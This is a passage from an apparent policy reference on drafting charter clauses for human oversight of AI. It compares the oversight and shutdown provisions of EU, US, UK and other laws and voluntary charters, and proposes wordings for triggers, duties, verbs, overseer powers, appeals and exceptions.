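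The argument is strongest when no person ever considers the claimant's circumstances. Someone who lost a benefit automatically and had nobody to appeal to would have a serious complaint under human rights law. The complaint would be much weaker if the agency offered a prompt hearing afterwards, even if no caseworker had checked the flag first.

More modestly, the convention may influence human rights law gradually. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, argues that the convention's principles, which include transparency and oversight, can be used to interpret and develop human rights standards. A future court could therefore give transparency and oversight more weight than the negotiators did, but a charter drafter can't count on that.

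### Who has ratified the convention

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more, including at least three from member states.

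It takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Even if four states had ratified it in early December 2026, it would not have applied until April 2027.

Once in force, the convention will cover public authorities and companies that act for them, which would include the benefits agency. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence.

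### What US federal agencies must do

US federal agencies already have binding duties. Vought's memorandum M-25-21, as issued in April 2025, requires the following for any use that counts as high-impact:

- **Training:** Operators need "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it.
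- **Oversight:** The agency must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases".
- **Fail-safe:** The system needs an appropriate fail-safe "when practicable" and consistent with the agency's existing practices.
- **Review and appeal:** People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to "a timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
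- **Discontinuation:** The agency must safely stop using the AI if the use does not comply.

A general course on AI would not meet the memorandum's training duty for caseworkers who use a particular fraud model, because they need to know which errors that model makes. The memorandum also requires assessment. An agency could test caseworkers with planted errors, although a short quiz would probably be enough.

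By contrast, the memorandum's oversight duty is almost circular, since it requires oversight suitable for uses that need oversight. The EU's Article 14 at least lists what overseers must be able to do, including overriding an output. A federal benefits agency with two reviewers for 10,000 flags could claim that this was suitable, and the memorandum would provide no clear basis for rejecting the claim.

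Agencies may use an existing appeals process for decisions made with AI. This is sensible because claimants don't have to learn a second procedure, and the memorandum tells agencies not to burden them unnecessarily. However, the memorandum's minimum safeguards don't include telling claimants that AI contributed to the decision. Claimants who don't know that a model flagged their claim can still appeal the result, but they are unlikely to ask whether the flag was wrong.

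Two duties make it easier to find out who is responsible. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. A charter could adopt both with little effort. If the fraud model later proved unreliable, the agency would know who had approved it and what warnings they had received.

The duty to discontinue is the strongest of the five because it has a clear consequence. But an agency can avoid it by reclassifying the use, as some did before the April 2026 deadline.

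The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a company that sells a fraud model to one has to support these safeguards only if the contract or another law requires it. The agency remains responsible for AI that others develop or use on its behalf, so its contract should require training materials, test access and a working stop control. The memorandum doesn't cover AI components of national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to apply the high-impact safeguards.

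Claimants also cannot enforce the memorandum, which according to a footnote "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant who never got a human review would have to use another law, such as one governing benefit appeals. OMB checks compliance mainly through reports and published inventories, and its director can replace the rules without a vote in Congress, as the director did in 2025.

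### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Until recently, the UK had much the same rule on automated decisions as the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The new articles allow most solely automated decisions, which were previously prohibited, if the organisation provides safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

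The rules apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The organisation must then give the affected person information about the decision and enable them to:

- make their case
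- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision

These safeguards can all come after the decision. A British benefits agency could stop a payment automatically and wait for the claimant to object, by which time the claimant may have missed a rent payment. The Act sets no deadline for human intervention, although ministers can add one by regulation.

Stricter rules apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. The agency then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or permits the decision. A fraud model that used medical records to assess disability claims would have to meet this test, but one that used only addresses and bank details might not.

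"Meaningful" is better than "solely" for drafting because it makes clear that a token signature isn't enough. The Act doesn't define it further, but ministers can make regulations specifying which arrangements count, subject to Parliament's approval. Those regulations could set a demanding standard or accept a quick check.

Under this test, the claimant loses the safeguards in these articles, including the right to contest the decision, once a caseworker is meaningfully involved, even though a careful caseworker can still be wrong. Benefits law may provide an appeal anyway, but a charter should include a right to appeal whether or not a person took part in the original decision.

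#### Different tests for the police and intelligence services

The police have a separate version of the rules, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026, according to *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the official text as amended. It covers only decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is a useful fallback for a charter because it keeps the human check even when the agency cannot tell the person about the decision.

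The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their rules on automated decisions apply only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The rules would therefore not apply if an officer could have rejected the output but never looked at it. Charter drafters should watch for this difference, since "a caseworker reviews every flag before payment stops" requires a review, while "a caseworker can review every flag" only allows one.

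#### How the UK rules work in practice

ICO's *What is ADM?* explains that automated decision-making under the UK rules need not involve AI or a complex algorithm. Those rules could therefore apply to an automated rule about shared bank accounts, which the US memorandum does not cover.

Organisations don't always recognise that they make automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding suggests agencies should check what their reviewers do before claiming that a human is involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that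 organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The ICO published more detailed guidance in draft on 31 March 2026, and regulations in force since 12 May require it to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expected the code by the end of the year. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A charter that borrows the phrase "meaningful human involvement" should therefore define it, for instance by requiring that the reviewer read the file and be able to change the result.

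### South Korea, Canada and three US states, as of the end of 2025

Other governments have adopted rules that a drafter might borrow. At the end of 2025, the main duties in South Korea, California and Colorado did not yet apply, and Colorado had already postponed its law once. Drafters should check the current text of all five sets of rules before relying on them.

**South Korea's** AI Basic Act, due to take effect on 22 January 2026, nearly covers both invented examples. Its list of high-impact AI includes systems used in producing drinking water and in public bodies' decisions about eligibility for services. Businesses that provide such AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. But a waterworks that buys a controller might count as a user, and the duty would then fall on the controller's provider.

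**Canada's** Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at the upper two, a person must make the final decision. This saves reviewers' time for the decisions that matter most, but doesn't ensure that they review them well.

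**California's** privacy regulations define human involvement more usefully. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must follow the rules on automated decisions, which apply to significant matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't bind public agencies, but a benefits agency could adopt the definition voluntarily.

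**Colorado's** 2024 AI law would let people appeal against an adverse decision in which a high-risk system played a substantial part, with human review "if technically feasible". The condition is strange because the usual obstacle to human review is the cost of staff. Legislators postponed the law until 30 June 2026.

**Montana's** 2025 Right to Compute Act is the most relevant to the waterworks because it covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. The original bill would have required deployers to be able to shut off the AI's control and return the infrastructure to human control. The enacted version appears to require only a risk management policy, so drafters should read the final text before citing it as a legal precedent for manual control.

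### The rules compared

None of these rules sets a minimum time for each review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and none clearly requires a waterworks to keep enough trained staff to set the chlorine dose by hand. The rows for South Korea, Canada and the three US states describe the rules as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | What the human must be able to do | Who enforces it |
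|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | States that ratify it | AI significantly affects human rights | Nothing specific, as human oversight is only recommended | Bodies chosen by each state |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | High-impact use | Interpret the output, intervene, and review decisions when appropriate | Agencies themselves, with reports to OMB |
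| UK data law | Organisations that use personal data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the affected person asks | ICO |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that provide high-impact AI | A listed use with a significant effect on safety or rights | Manage and supervise the system | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | One of the two highest impact levels | Make the final decision | Treasury Board |
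| California's privacy regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | A significant decision without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it and change the decision, if the business wants to avoid the rules | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado's AI law | Deployers of high-risk AI | An adverse decision about someone | Review the decision on appeal, if technically feasible | State attorney general |
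| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | AI controls all or part of a facility | Apparently nothing specific | Unclear |

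## How existing charters and codes phrase the duty

Voluntary charters could fill these gaps, because signatories can promise more than the law requires. But most charters are vaguer than the law, though the principle of human control is common. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles and found human control of technology in 69% of them. That category included human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of such decisions, and looser statements that people should stay in control, so a charter could count towards the 69% without giving anyone a power or a duty.

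It is more useful to sort charters by what the signatory promises. The benefits agency could make four kinds of promise about its fraud model:

- **A value:** "Our staff remain accountable for every decision."
- **A capability:** "Caseworkers can cancel any flag."
- **A procedure:** "Claimants can ask a named officer to reconsider."
- **A limit:** "The model never stops a payment by itself."

A journalist could show that the agency had broken the limit by finding one claimant whose payment the model had stopped. It is hard to think of anything that would break the value, because after any disaster the agency can still say its staff are accountable. A breach of the other two would be harder to show than a breach of the limit but easier than a breach of the value. The agency could comply with both even if caseworkers never cancelled a flag and the officer who reconsidered each case never changed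 a decision.

### Values

Some principles are little more than a label. *Examples of international principles*, an appendix by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, lists "Human oversight and accountability" among New Zealand's *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* principles and "Human participation" among those in a 2023 Brazilian bill. Neither label has a verb, so a reader can't tell whether the human must watch, decide or just be present. Full texts usually explain more, but people often remember only the label.

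UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is more careful. It accepts that people may choose to rely on AI, but adds that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It also says states should ensure that responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. This stops the agency from blaming its model. But the agency is a legal entity, so it could accept responsibility without any manager having to answer for the decision.

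Values are still useful for situations that nobody foresaw, and they can help people interpret a more specific clause. But they don't specify what the caseworker should do day to day.

### Capabilities

The OECD's AI principles became more specific in 2024. The 2019 version recommended safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision changed this to "capacity for human agency and oversight". It also added that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

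The new clause is an improvement because an inspector can test an override. But its passive wording doesn't specify who can override the system. At the waterworks, that could be the operator on shift or an engineer at the provider's office in another country, who may be asleep when the override is needed. Dubai's AI principles, which the city's digital office published in 2019, state that designated people should be able to override a system or reverse its decisions where it can significantly affect people's lives.

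The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines let organisations choose whether people take part in each decision, watch the system as it runs, or stay "in command", which can include "the ability to override a decision made by a system". The group's checklist also covers whether there is a stop button or procedure, and whether using it hands control to a human. A company can answer "no" to all of these questions and still have completed the checklist.

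#### Manual control

Charters and codes that promise an override or a stop button usually don't specify who does the work afterwards. The EU checklist's question about handing control to a human comes close to covering manual control, but it doesn't address whether that person still knows how to do the task.

Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which replaced an earlier voluntary standard in October 2025, goes further. One of its six practices is to maintain human control. It advises organisations to build in points where people can pause, override or shut down a system, and to ensure that critical functions can continue if the AI fails. For the waterworks, that would mean having a way to keep treating the water, but a second automatic controller might be enough. The guidance therefore doesn't clearly require anyone to be able to set the dose by hand.

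In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving recommended designing vehicles so that drivers almost never have to take over abruptly. This rule would have exposed the flaw in Uber's test car better than a general right for drivers to take over.

### Procedures

New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which government agencies began signing in 2020, defines human oversight as three tasks. Signatories name a contact for public inquiries about algorithms, provide a way to challenge or appeal decisions that algorithms inform, and clearly explain the role of humans in those decisions.

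A claimant could check all three commitments with a phone call, which most charters don't make possible. But an agency could meet them without anyone watching the system, and could meet the third by clearly explaining that humans have no role.

The New Zealand charter also varies its verb with the risk. Agencies rate how likely an algorithm is to cause unintended harm and how serious the harm would be. They must apply the charter when the risk is high, should apply it when the risk is moderate, and could apply it when the risk is low. This saves effort on minor tools, though each agency rates its own algorithms.

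The US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in October 2022, is the most detailed on procedure. It says people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, "where appropriate". They should also have "access to a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems" when the system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest. It adds that the operators need training and that the process should not place an unreasonable burden on the public.

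The Blueprint also recommends public reports, whenever possible, on how timely and effective these human processes are, which would help expose reviews that exist only on paper. The Blueprint's main weakness as a model is that it mostly addresses the public ("you should be able to…"), so it is often unclear who must provide these processes.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was never binding and, according to its legal notice, was not US government policy. The White House removed it from its website when the administration changed in January 2025, and it survives in an archive. Drafters can still borrow its wording, but shouldn't cite it as a current American commitment.

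A procedure can also give a person a very small role. AI researchers and others drew up the Asilomar principles in 2017, and a California resolution on LegiScan, a legislation database, reproduces them. Under one of the principles, an AI system involved in a court decision should provide an explanation "auditable by a competent human authority". The human can check the explanation but does not necessarily get the power to change the decision.

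A set of principles from the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning is unusual in listing the ways its commitment to human oversight can fail, including "Review in name only" and "Agents acting beyond their mandate". Listing such failures in a charter makes it harder for a signatory to present rubber-stamp approval as oversight.

### Limits

UNESCO's recommendation also sets a limit: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Automatic safety devices such as the waterworks' interlock need some exception, but "as a rule" looks like a loophole. A better exception would cover only automatic actions that protect people.

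UNESCO recommends that a human make the final decision when that decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. Stopping a benefit could qualify if the charter makes clear that reversibility depends on the effect on the claimant.

Other limits concern whether to build or run a system at all. The G7's Hiroshima principles, in a copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, include a rule that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". The rule restricts harmful systems but doesn't reserve any decision for a person.

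The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which a coalition of civil society groups published in 2018, require an institution to terminate its AI system if human control of it is no longer possible. This is one of the strictest promises in these texts. To apply it, the waterworks would have to decide what counts as losing control, such as a takeover drill that no operator on the rota can pass.

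### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 makes a more concrete promise about stopping AI than most charters do, but it doesn't assign that task to a person. The French president's office published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, Japan, the UK, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, though early press reports gave different counts.

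The signatories say the text builds on earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The call is probably the appeal described in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In that appeal, leaders from more than twenty countries asked on 21 September for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI. France did not sign it.

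In the Paris text, developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise also covers training and internal use, which is its best feature because oversight duties often start only when a system reaches customers. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which stopping a run took 2.5 hours, which shows that shutdown can be slow even inside the company that built the system.

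The wording still leaves developers a good deal of room:

- **What counts as a shutdown:** The examples are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a developer could argue that restricting a model is enough.
- **Which copies it covers:** A developer can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish models in this form.
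- **Who acts:** The word "human" doesn't appear anywhere in the declaration. "Oversight" appears twice, both times in the sense of supervising organisations.
- **When and how fast:** The declaration contains no trigger for a shutdown, no time limit and no duty to test the mechanism.

A signatory could therefore keep this promise without giving any employee the authority to stop a model.

The declaration's verbs also vary in strength, which a reader skimming it could easily miss. Developers "commit" to the shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards and "recognize the importance" of internal rules that require real-time monitoring. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure, which doesn't require them to finish one.

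The declaration affirms that every actor is responsible according to its role, but its specific commitments are for policy makers, researchers and developers. It therefore gives the benefits agency and the waterworks no oversight duties, though it could still affect them. If a developer shut down the model behind the agency's AI agent, caseworkers would have to take over the agent's work at once, and developers have not promised to warn them.

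Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement. The criticism is fair, since the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. Signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which is a start on follow-up. A developer could use the repository to publish stress-test results, such as how long its last shutdown test took.

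### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 give human accountability a prominent place but include no promise of a particular mechanism. In September, King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could jointly support a set of principles. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, notes that people from government and civil society also attended. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the text developed through further confidential discussions. The foundation, a British charity that hosts such talks, then published it.

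*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises all ten principles. The most relevant is that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Another extends the principles to the physical world, which would include a waterworks. The rest include caution with the most advanced AI, honesty and transparency by design, and fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

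News outlets have already interpreted the accountability principle differently. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as humans keeping responsibility for the most consequential decisions. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a rule that humans must always be in control. At the launch, George Osborne of OpenAI also spoke of ensuring "that people are always in control".

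Promising human control is a much bigger commitment than promising accountability. The director of the benefits agency can be accountable for a payment that the model stopped overnight, even though nobody was able to prevent it. A charter meant to ensure control therefore has to require it explicitly.

Each principle also comes with "practical implications", according to *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer by the news site Thesis9 that draws on Politico's reporting. Under the accountability principle, people should be able to appeal to a human being if AI was involved in one of the most consequential decisions they face, such as those in health, justice, education and security.

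This is more useful than the principle because it gives the affected person something to ask for. It also seems to apply whenever AI is "involved", so it would still cover the fraud model if a caseworker signed the decision. Thesis9 does not list benefits among its examples, but its wording could include them.

The principles are meant to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and the Ditchley Foundation states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". This limited aim probably made it easier for rival companies to agree, and the group finished in less than three months. But a text can be specific without being regulation. For example, New Zealand's charter is also voluntary, and it requires signatories to name someone the public can contact.

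It is also unclear who has committed to the principles. The foundation says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among other organisations, took part, but its announcement does not list any signatories. Thesis9 nevertheless writes that companies have put their names to the principles. Signing them would clearly commit a company, but taking part in the discussion or welcoming its result would not.

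At the launch, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that in practice engineers would have to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system as it changes, and be "equipped to intervene when things go wrong". His description is closer to an oversight clause than the accountability principle is.

### The wordings compared

The table covers each text's main provisions on human oversight or shutdown. The trigger is the situation in which the promise applies.

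| Text | Verb | Who is addressed | Trigger | Power given to a person | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | "Should", plus checklist questions | Developers and deployers | Use of an AI system | Depends on the arrangement chosen, but can include override | Self-assessment |
| OECD principles (2024) | "Should" | Organisations and people that develop or run AI | Undue harm or undesired behaviour | Override, repair or safe shutdown, by nobody in particular | OECD reports on progress |
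| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | "Should" | Mainly states | Irreversible or life-and-death decisions | Make the final decision | Periodic reports by states |
| New Zealand's Algorithm Charter (2020) | "Commit" | Government agencies that sign | The agency's own risk rating | Ask questions and appeal | Review after the first year |
| US Blueprint (2022, archived) | "Should" | Mostly the public | Possible meaningful effect on rights, opportunities or access to services | Opt out where appropriate, and reach someone who can fix the problem | Public reports whenever possible |
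| Dubai's principles (2019) | "Should" | Developers and operators | Significant effect on people's lives | Override the system or reverse its decisions | Self-assessment |
| Australia's guidance (2025) | Instructions, such as "maintain" | Organisations that develop or use AI | Use of an AI system | Pause, override or shut down | The organisation's own monitoring |
| Paris Call (2026) | "Commit" for shutdown, weaker verbs elsewhere | Developers of frontier models | None stated for a shutdown | None specified | Published evaluation findings, with no deadline |
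| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | "Must" for accountability | Those who build and use AI | The highest stakes | Appeal to a human being | No body to check compliance |

The most common omission is a time limit. The Blueprint's "quickly" comes closest to one, but the agency could call three weeks quick while the claimant's rent is due on Friday. The promises to stop a system also lack a time limit. A shutdown that takes an hour would satisfy the Paris wording, but it would come far too late for a chlorine overdose that reaches homes in 20 minutes.

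These texts also rarely call for evidence that the human can do the job. Most treat oversight as something an organisation either has or lacks. The main exception is the Blueprint, which calls for reports on effectiveness but doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A signatory could therefore keep nearly every promise in the table even if its staff missed four in five errors.

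The texts also cover the affected person's right to appeal in more detail than the overseer's position. New Zealand's charter gives a claimant a point of contact and a way to appeal, but its oversight commitment doesn't protect a caseworker who cancels a flag against a manager's wishes.

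## Drafting the clause

A promise of human oversight often starts as a sentence like this:

> AI systems that affect safety or rights should remain under human oversight and manual control.

Real charters contain similar lines. Organisations that sign *The Charter* from ISIT, a European group that promotes sustainable IT, commit to "Ensuring human oversight is in place for all high-risk activities". The benefits agency and the waterworks could sign either sentence and change nothing. It would be hard to show later that they had broken it, because both sentences leave open who has to act and what that person must be able to do.

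The steps below close the gaps one at a time. The suggested wordings and model clauses are original to this reference unless the text names a source.

### The trigger

"Affect" covers too much and settles too little. A spell-checker that garbles a letter affects a claimant slightly, while the agency could argue that its fraud model affects nobody because a caseworker decides. A drafter could write:

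- **A general test:** "any AI system whose output can significantly affect a person's safety or rights"
- **A list:** "the systems named in the annex"
- **A list with a general test behind it:** "the uses listed in the annex, and any other automated system that can injure someone or materially influence a decision about a person's rights, whether or not a person approves its output"

A general test is the shortest option, and a list lets a signatory estimate the cost before signing. Combining the two suits most charters best because the clause is then predictable for known uses and still covers new ones.

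The list should name functions, such as flagging people for investigation, and not just sectors, such as welfare. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025), a set of optional tools for assessing AI risks, has separate questions about function and sector. Its example is a civil service recruitment tool, which can harm vulnerable groups even though it is not in a safety-critical sector. A list of sectors could leave out that tool but include low-risk software, such as an agency's spell-checker.

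Triggers that compare one system with another can also leave a signatory with no covered systems. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company behind the leaders could have signed with no model covered. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A trigger based on possible harm avoids the problem.

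### Who carries the duty

The weak sentence places a duty on "AI systems", which cannot keep promises. The simplest fix is to start with "Each signatory will…", which works if all signatories do the same kind of work. If a charter is open to both providers and deployers, it needs separate duties: "Providers will build in a stop control. Deployers will give trained staff the authority to use it."

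The White House commitments show what happens without that split. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 largely don't develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. But Meta, which does develop models, also scored zero, and companies may have security reasons not to publish how they protect weights.

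A third wording names a role: "For each covered system, the signatory will publish the job title of the person responsible for oversight." This makes it harder for two managers to each assume that the other is in charge. A job title, such as "the operations manager" at the waterworks, works better than an abstract function because it needs less interpretation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret that commitment and focuses on the measure defining these four roles because it most needs clarification.

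The duty should also apply when the signatory outsources the work. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems used "on behalf of" public authorities, which the European Commission says is meant to prevent circumvention. A charter can cover systems that a signatory uses "or that others use on its behalf".

Some promises also depend on the supplier. The waterworks cannot give its operators a separate stop switch if the controller has no place to connect one. *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand's AI Forum, recommends setting oversight requirements for each system and documenting them in the design or procurement papers. A charter could add: "The signatory will not buy a covered system that lacks the controls its overseers need."

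### "Should", "will", "shall" or "commit to"

Governments often sign texts that they don't want to be legally binding, so their lawyers have thought hard about the wording. The *Guidance Note* from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) replaces "shall" with "will" and "obligations" with "commitments". Hill (2024), a consultant to the British foreign ministry, gives much the same advice in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology*.

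American practice is more cautious. An archived State Department guide, *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, warns against "shall", "agree" and "undertake". It also generally advises against "will", because readers may disagree about whether it binds, and suggests "should" or "intend to" instead. In a later statement to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States reserved "shall" and "agree" for binding texts. It also quoted a textbook by Hill, who writes that most states use a less mandatory term, such as "will", in non-binding texts.

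These conventions concern deals between states. Whether a benefits agency's charter has legal effect depends on national law and the whole text, so a drafter worried about this should ask a local lawyer rather than rely on the choice of verb. Even between states, one word doesn't determine legal effect. An arrangement between the UK and Rwanda that Hill quotes uses "shall" in the sentence that keeps individuals from enforcing it in court.

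For a voluntary charter, the choice comes down to this:

| Verb | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Should" | Easy to sign, and suits advice to others | A signatory that does nothing has ignored advice, not broken a promise |
| "Will" | Plain, and a failure is easy to recognise | Some American lawyers may read it as binding |
| "Shall" | Familiar from contracts and statutes | Suggests a legal duty that the charter doesn't create |
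| "Commit to" | Clearly a promise | Only as strong as the verb that follows it |

"Will" is usually the best verb for a promise. "Commit to" works equally well before a definite act, but "commit to promoting human oversight" binds an organisation to very little. The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) uses "commit" for broad aims, such as responsible use, and "We will" for practical steps, such as organisations putting their AI policy on their website. This division is sensible as long as the important promises use "We will".

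A charter can reserve "must" for requirements that already exist in law, so that a claimant can quickly see which sentences a court might enforce. A US regulation on agency guidance, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 22. Foreign Relations § 22.313.2*, generally restricts words like "shall" and "must" in this way.

The diplomatic wording in DFAT's table replaces "have the right" with "may". This change needs care in clauses about affected people, because "claimants may ask for a review" doesn't oblige anyone to carry one out. It is safer to make the agency the subject: "If a claimant asks, the agency will review the decision."

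### The powers

"Human oversight and manual control" could mean anything from reading a dashboard to running the plant by hand. Each of these wordings promises more than the one before:

- "Overseers will be able to intervene."
- "Overseers will be able to override any output, suspend the system and stop it in a safe state."
- "Overseers will be able to do all this before serious harm occurs, and trained staff will be able to carry on the task without the system."

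The first option suits a charter whose signatories have nothing in common, but it lets each of them choose whichever power costs the least to provide. The second is easy to inspect. The third costs the most, but it is the only one that provides manual control.

A general charter can loosen the last part without making it meaningless: "…carry on the task without the system, or safely do without the task until the system is back." The agency could go a week without screening claims, but the waterworks would still have to keep its operators in practice.

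The third wording also needs a sentence for faults that happen too fast for people to stop: "Where nobody could act in time, the signatory will install and test an automatic safeguard." Without this, a signatory could either break its promise or delay a protective device until somebody approves it.

### The overseer's time and authority

A clause can list every power reviewers need and still leave two of them to handle 10,000 flags a month. Most drafts address this with a phrase such as "adequate resources". The AI Forum's description of oversight as "active and empowered, not symbolic" is a good aim, but two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a caseworker is empowered.

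A drafter can set review time as a standard, such as "enough time to read the whole file", or as a number, such as "at least 12 minutes for each flag". The number is easy to check against the payroll, but it can become the maximum in practice and, unlike the standard, it makes no sense when the task changes. A charter for many organisations can combine them: "Each signatory will measure how long a proper check takes, publish the result and allow at least that long."

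The clause also has to specify what happens when reviewers have too much work. If it doesn't, managers will usually shorten the checks, because that is the least visible solution. The agency's clause needs this sentence: "If there are more flags than caseworkers can check in this time, the agency will let the remaining payments continue." This will let some fraud through, and managers who find that unacceptable can hire more reviewers.

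The charter can give overseers authority in two sentences: "Overseers can use these powers without asking permission. The signatory will not penalise anyone for using them in good faith."

### What affected persons can ask for

The weak sentence doesn't mention the people it is meant to protect. "People can contact us with questions about AI" would at least give them a point of contact. The AI Office (2024), the part of the European Commission that supervises the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, offered a better pledge in the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges. Organisations that chose it would give people clear explanations when a decision "prepared, recommended or taken" by an AI system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

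Those three verbs are worth copying. The fraud model prepares a decision even when a caseworker signs it, so the claimant would still get an explanation. But an explanation doesn't release a withheld payment. A fuller wording adds a new decision, a deadline and a consequence for missing it: "If the claimant objects, a caseworker who did not take part will decide again within three working days. If the agency misses this deadline, it will release the payment."

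At the waterworks, residents could ask for answers to their questions as well as a public report after a serious dosing error.

### Exceptions with written reasons

Signatories will want exceptions, and some are reasonable. An operator may have to act before doing the paperwork, and an agency investigating organised fraud may not want to reveal immediately what the model found. If the charter offers no exceptions, signatories will tend to read them into its vague wording.

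Charters usually allow exceptions by requiring human oversight "where appropriate". This wording is flexible, but it doesn't require anyone to decide anything, so an agency that never considered the matter looks the same as one that considered it carefully. Requiring oversight "unless the chief executive records the reasons" at least produces a decision and a document. The strongest version adds a time limit and interim protections: "The chief executive can allow an exception for up to 30 days, and will publish the reasons and what will protect people in the meantime."

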